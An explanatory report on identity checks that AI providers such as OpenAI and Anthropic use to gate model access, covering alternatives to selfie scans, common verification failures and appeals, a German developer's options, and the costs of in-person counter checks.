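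The public may also want features that conflict with the proposal. Ayae Ide and Tanusree Sharma interviewed 23 people in the United States and Europe for a study published in 2025. Participants suggested repeated biometric checks, credentials that expire and government supervision of the issuers. Such measures would make it harder to rent out a credential, but would require people to show their faces repeatedly.

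The best-known system of this kind is World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It scans people's irises with a special device and uses zero-knowledge proofs when they log in elsewhere, so the service they log in to receives no name or picture. Many people would still find letting a company scan their eyes worse than sending a selfie to Persona. A state could avoid this objection by issuing the same kind of credential from an ID card, without any new biometrics.

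### Avoiding a face scan and avoiding an app

Many people who object to a selfie would be happy to use a phone app, but others have no smartphone or don't want a government app on theirs. A provider that offers a wallet as the only alternative to the selfie helps just the first group.

| Route | Least the service can learn | Who else may learn of the visit | Face scan | Phone app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
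| EU wallet | One field, such as "over 18" | Nobody, if the rules work | Depends on how the country sets it up | Yes |
| Mobile driving licence | One field | The state, if the system contacts it | Often, at set-up | Yes |
| EU age app | "Over 18" | Nobody, if it works as designed | Depends on how the user first proves their age | Yes |
| Bank identity | "Over 18" in the Netherlands; name and national number in Sweden | Bank or scheme operator | Sometimes, when opening the account | Not everywhere |
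| Credit card | Card details | Bank and payment company | No | Only if the bank approves payments by app |
| China's network ID | Confirmation that the person is genuine | The state | Yes, at set-up | Yes |
| Personhood credential | One person, one pseudonym | Nobody, if it works as designed | Depends on the issuer; an iris scan for World | Usually |

Apart from the card readers and counters that some countries have, only the credit card and the bank identity with a code device or chip card can avoid both. The German wallet takes its data from the ID card's chip, so anyone who can set it up could also use the card directly with a USB reader. The wallet therefore adds nothing for Germans who object to apps. Its advantages are that it is convenient and works abroad.

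The eIDAS regulation protects people who don't want a wallet app, at least on paper. Using a wallet is voluntary, and services may not restrict or disadvantage anyone who goes without one. Services must also keep accepting other existing means of identification, so a provider operating in the EU couldn't replace the selfie with the wallet for everyone.

Wallet users also need a reliable fallback. If a security breach makes a wallet unreliable, Article 5e requires the member state to suspend it without undue delay, and to withdraw it if the problem lasts more than three months.

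Wallets could also lead services to ask for identification more often. Customers find photographing a passport tedious, which discourages companies from requiring it, but tapping "agree" takes seconds. A public register of what each service requests may restrain the worst of them, but a provider that asks for a full name because it is now easy will probably get it from most people. The option to share a single field doesn't help users whose provider always asks for more.

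These routes do little for people without documents. The wallet, the mobile licence and the network ID all start from a state record, and banks want a document before they open an account. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Some personhood credentials could come from other issuers, such as a community organisation that vouches for its members, but the provider would then have to decide whether to trust an issuer that can't tell if somebody has already registered elsewhere.

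## Offering an alternative and handling failures, refusals and appeals

Some legitimate users with valid documents fail an identity check, and others pass but still don't get access. OpenAI's developer forum contains many such complaints. People rarely post about a check that worked, so the complaints can't be used to estimate how often checks go wrong, but a provider can use them to find weak points in its own process.

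### Where checks break down

According to Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities*, poor image capture is the most common reason checks reject legitimate users. A second photo usually solves the problem, if the user can submit one. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a forum thread about the 2025 launch of OpenAI's developer check, one user's first attempt failed because the photo of their licence was blurry. The retry link had expired, and the refresh button on OpenAI's page kept producing the same dead link. Persona told another user that it handles only the check and referred them back to OpenAI, whose support chat had not answered for days.

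Sessions can also expire before people finish. In the thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a developer whose phone's main camera didn't work ran out of time and could not start again. OpenAI's support account replied that the company was investigating expired sessions and the refresh button.

A result can get lost or change between the vendor and the provider. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, two users describe completing Persona's steps for OpenAI's cybersecurity programme and then reading that their identity "couldn't be verified" or their account was ineligible. One of them had saved the data exchanged between their browser and OpenAI's servers, which listed the account as eligible before the check and as eligible but "failed" afterwards. The user accepted that this didn't prove a fault, since Persona might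 have rejected them, and asked only whether OpenAI's record matched Persona's. The user says support kept replying that it could not override results.

Vendors usually report results through webhooks, which are messages that one server sends to another when something happens. Stripe's *Before going live* advises customers to test that their systems handle these messages correctly. A provider could also automatically compare the vendor's results with its own records every night to catch any that went missing.

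The other user in that thread may have been unable to satisfy two of OpenAI's rules at once. The programme requires individuals to turn on Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI doesn't offer to accounts that an enterprise manages or whose email domain a company has claimed. The user's work address was not eligible, so support suggested a personal one. But OpenAI lets each person verify only one account, and this user had had access through the work account since April. If they had verified their identity for that account, the personal one would have looked like a second. Nobody in the thread confirmed this explanation.

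The limit of one account per person also affects people who verify their accounts in the wrong order. A user in the thread about o3 verified a personal account first, and the check then failed for the much older business account that needed verification. OpenAI's support account suggested using another ID or waiting 90 days, but waiting no longer helps because the limit is now permanent. Self-employed people are better off first verifying the account that needs access.

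OpenAI's support account explained in the same thread that the "unable to verify" error was expected when an organisation triggered an "integrity flag", even if its ID was valid. Someone who sees that message may keep photographing a valid passport.

Approval doesn't guarantee access either. OpenAI warns that approval for one product, organisation or workspace may not carry over to another, and that a feature may need a separate review or a sufficient usage budget. In Daybreak, an organisation owner also has to turn on access for a specific project, which can't be the default one. Changes can take 15 minutes to take effect. Even then, members at the lower Blue level get fewer refusals from some models, but not from Astra.

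### What users can do after a failure

OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification result, so users can only retry or appeal, and only if the notice or the product offers that option. In 2025, OpenAI's support account still mentioned rare manual exceptions.

OpenAI told some individual Daybreak Blue members that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. "This was our error," it wrote. It didn't say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed or had affected people who met the rules. The affected members have to apply again under the current requirements and may not get their access back. It would have been fairer to let them keep access for a few weeks while they repeated the check, unless OpenAI had a particular reason to suspect them.

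Anthropic lets people who have used up their verification attempts submit a help form, and it promises to look at their case. People who are banned after a check need a separate appeal form, which goes to the Safeguards team. The ban may have nothing to do with the ID. Anthropic's page gives no deadline for answering either form.

### A procedure without dead ends

A provider can avoid most of these problems with seven steps.

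1. Tell people about the check before they pay or upload anything. One forum user bought credits to try two new models and then couldn't use them because the verification session had expired. The notice should give the reason for the check, the vendor, the accepted documents, the deletion date, the other routes and what happens to people who decline. The provider should also screen the account first. If a billing problem would rule it out anyway, there is no reason to collect a passport.

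2. Offer the routes side by side. On Deutsche Post's *Digital identification on the POSTIDENT portal*, a client's customers can choose between a post office branch, a video call, the ID card's chip and an automated check. A provider could therefore offer both a counter and a card reader through one contract. According to Deutsche Post's *POSTIDENT help area for business customers*, foreign companies can use the service for the German market. The route must also work without a phone. The German health insurer AOK lets members identify themselves at a post office, but they have to request the voucher through an app.

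3. Allow a second attempt, and then offer another method. An expired session shouldn't count as an attempt. Repeating the same check helps with a blurry picture but not with an old portrait or a worn card, which will probably fail again. Deutsche Post's portal automatically offers another procedure to customers who can't complete the one they chose. A limit on attempts is still sensible, because Stripe warns that fraudsters can abuse the process and run up the provider's bill.

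4. Have a person review disputed results, with the power to change them. The reviewer should compare the vendor's result with the provider's record and look at the pictures, and can invite the user to a video call if they leave any doubt. Five working days is a reasonable deadline, and the user should keep their existing access until then. Persona doesn't review cases for its customers, so a provider that uses it needs its own reviewers. Counters make mistakes too. Deutsche Post accepts complaints about wrong data by email from its client's registered contact, so a user whose name the clerk misspelled has to go through the AI provider.

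5. Give a reason for refusal that the user can act on. OpenAI's message that an identity couldn't be verified "or your account is ineligible" covers two different problems with different remedies. A provider can separate them without helping forgers. "The card has expired", "the name doesn't match your account", "this person has already verified another account" and "the problem is with your account, not your ID" reveal nothing about how the software detects a fake. If the provider suspects forgery, it can say that it doubts the document is genuine and explain how to get a review.

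6. Delete the images when the time for appeals is over, including pictures from sessions that people never finished. Some vendors make this harder. Stripe tells its customers to delete their own record and then send the user to Stripe's support to remove the copy that Stripe keeps. A provider should make that second request itself, if the contract allows it. Persona's *Plans to meet any business challenge* lists advanced settings for redaction and permissions only from the middle plan upward, so a small company should ask what it can delete on the cheapest one. Deutsche Post keeps identification data for at most three months, and the client sets the exact period in the contract.

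7. Keep a basic service open to people who decline. OpenAI lets them keep the access they already have, which is a good rule. A provider that can't do this, for instance because it checks people at login, should at least let them export their conversations and refund the unused part of their subscription or credits.

A provider that offers identity checks at a post office counter needs to consider which type of coupon to use. Deutsche Post's *Information on the additional fee for offline coupons* describes a generic paper coupon that costs extra, has no unique case number, never expires and allows duplicate checks. The personalised coupon has a case number that the provider can link to an account, and users can download the coupon as a PDF and print it.

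### A developer in Germany who doesn't want a face scan

Suppose Jana, a self-employed developer in Leipzig, builds software for small firms on OpenAI's API. She wants to use a newer model, and OpenAI asks her for an ID and a selfie. She doesn't mind showing her ID card but doesn't want software to measure her face. She should decide what to do before she opens Persona's page, because Persona asks for consent to biometric processing at the start, and a session she abandons may expire permanently. Meanwhile, she can keep using the models she already has access to.

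She can ask OpenAI for another method, such as having an employee compare the pictures. The request will probably fail, since OpenAI's published rules offer no other method, but it is still worth asking in writing because a written refusal is useful evidence in a complaint. The same request is slightly more likely to succeed at Anthropic, whose staff can already open verification records, but she would still have to send them a selfie.

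A formal objection won't help a user with a German ID card, because the face scan and the photo of the card both need her consent, which she can refuse or later withdraw. Refusing protects her data but doesn't give her access to the model.

She can also ask OpenAI for a copy of the data it holds on her. This is free, and the company normally has a month to answer, or up to three in complicated cases. The copy would probably tell her little if she has never started a check. It would be much more useful after a failed one, because the stored result is personal data and she can also ask how the software reached it. The forum user who wanted to know whether OpenAI had recorded the right result could make the same request.

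She can complain for free and without a lawyer to the data protection authority in Saxony, where she lives. The authority would normally pass the case to its Irish counterpart, and such cases often take years. A complaint could eventually make OpenAI offer everyone another route, but it won't help with her project this month. Her case would also be fairly weak, because she keeps the access she already had.

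A business account is unlikely to avoid the scan, because OpenAI and Anthropic can both ask whoever verifies an organisation for a personal ID and a selfie. Jana may also lack the right paperwork, since many freelancers in Germany have no entry in the commercial register. OpenAI accepts a tax identifier or an equivalent, but Anthropic asks for a business registration number.

Working in a client's account is more promising. If one of Jana's clients has its own OpenAI organisation and somebody there is willing to verify it, the client can add her as a member. OpenAI's support account gave similar advice in 2025, telling developers with a blocked ID to have another eligible owner verify. Jana would avoid the scan unless OpenAI later starts checking individual members, but she could use the model only for that client's work.

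An unverified user can switch to another provider, but going through a reseller may not restore access to the restricted models. One forum user reported that requests to them also failed through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI companies. An open-weight model on the user's own computer or a rented server would work immediately, if one is good enough for the job and the user can pay for the hardware.

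She can't arrange the check herself at a post office, because only the company that wants the check can order it. If she went to a notary instead, OpenAI would have no procedure for accepting the result. To meet a deadline this week, her realistic choices are a client's account, an open model or the model she already uses.

### What a counter option costs

Suppose a provider checks 100,000 people a year and 2% of them, or 2,000, choose to be checked in person at a counter. Stripe's published price for comparing an ID with a selfie is €1.25 per successful check.

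The price of an ID check at a post office counter is harder to find. Deutsche Post charges for Postident according to a separate price list (*Allgemeine Geschäftsbedingungen der Deutschen Post für POSTIDENT*, 2021), and its help pages for businesses give no figures. The Austrian post office, Österreichische Post, publishes the price of a similar service. Its *Ident.Brief* (2026) is a letter that a postal worker hands over only after checking the recipient's passport, ID card or driving licence. Recipients who aren't at home have their ID checked when they collect the letter at a post office counter. The letter costs €17.20 before tax for up to 50 grams. The service covers only Austria, so its price is a rough guide to what a German counter check might cost.

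- If everyone takes the selfie check: 100,000 × €1.25 = €125,000.
- If 2% choose the counter: 98,000 × €1.25 + 2,000 × €17.20 = €122,500 + €34,400 = €156,900.

The counter adds €31,900, or about 26%, to the total cost, which is 32 cents per person spread over everyone. Each further percentage point of people who choose the counter adds €15,950. If 10% chose it, the total would be €284,500, more than twice the cost of selfies alone.

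The counter looks less expensive when compared with Persona's prices. According to Persona's *Plans Overview*, the smallest plan starts at $250 a month for 500 "services", and each further one costs $1.50. Persona lists the ID check and the selfie as separate verifications, so one person may use two services. The table is based on the assumption that checks are spread evenly over the year.

| | Stripe | Persona, one service per person | Persona, two services per person |
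|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 selfie checks | €125,000 | $144,000 | $294,000 |
| 98,000 selfie checks | €122,500 | $141,000 | $288,000 |
| 2,000 counter checks | €34,400 | €34,400 | €34,400 |

The first Persona figure consists of $3,000 for 12 monthly fees, which cover 6,000 services, and $141,000 for the other 94,000. A provider of this size would negotiate a lower price, since Persona's larger plans have custom rates, and could probably negotiate one with a post office too.

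A cheaper way to check people in person in Germany is to have their ID checked when a parcel is delivered. DHL's *Prices for Service and Additional Fees* (2026) lists this check at €2.99 before tax, so 2,000 checks would cost €5,980 plus the price of the parcels. The provider would need the user's home address. It would also need their consent to share their data with DHL, unless it has another legal reason to do so. Someone who objects to a face scan may not want to give an AI company their address either.

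Failed checks could raise the selfie figures too. Stripe's price list gives a price per successful check, but according to its separate billing page, Stripe bills for every completed check, whether the result is "verified" or "unverified". If Stripe bills for both results and one attempt in ten fails, a provider would need about 108,900 attempts to verify 98,000 people, which would cost about €136,100 instead of €122,500.

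Staff time for human reviews may cost as much as the counter. If 5% of the 98,000 people who take the selfie check need a review, and each review takes ten minutes, reviewers would spend about 817 hours on them. At €40 an hour, that is roughly €32,700. The 5% and the hourly rate are assumptions. A provider that budgets only for the vendor's fee will be tempted to tell users that nobody can change the result.
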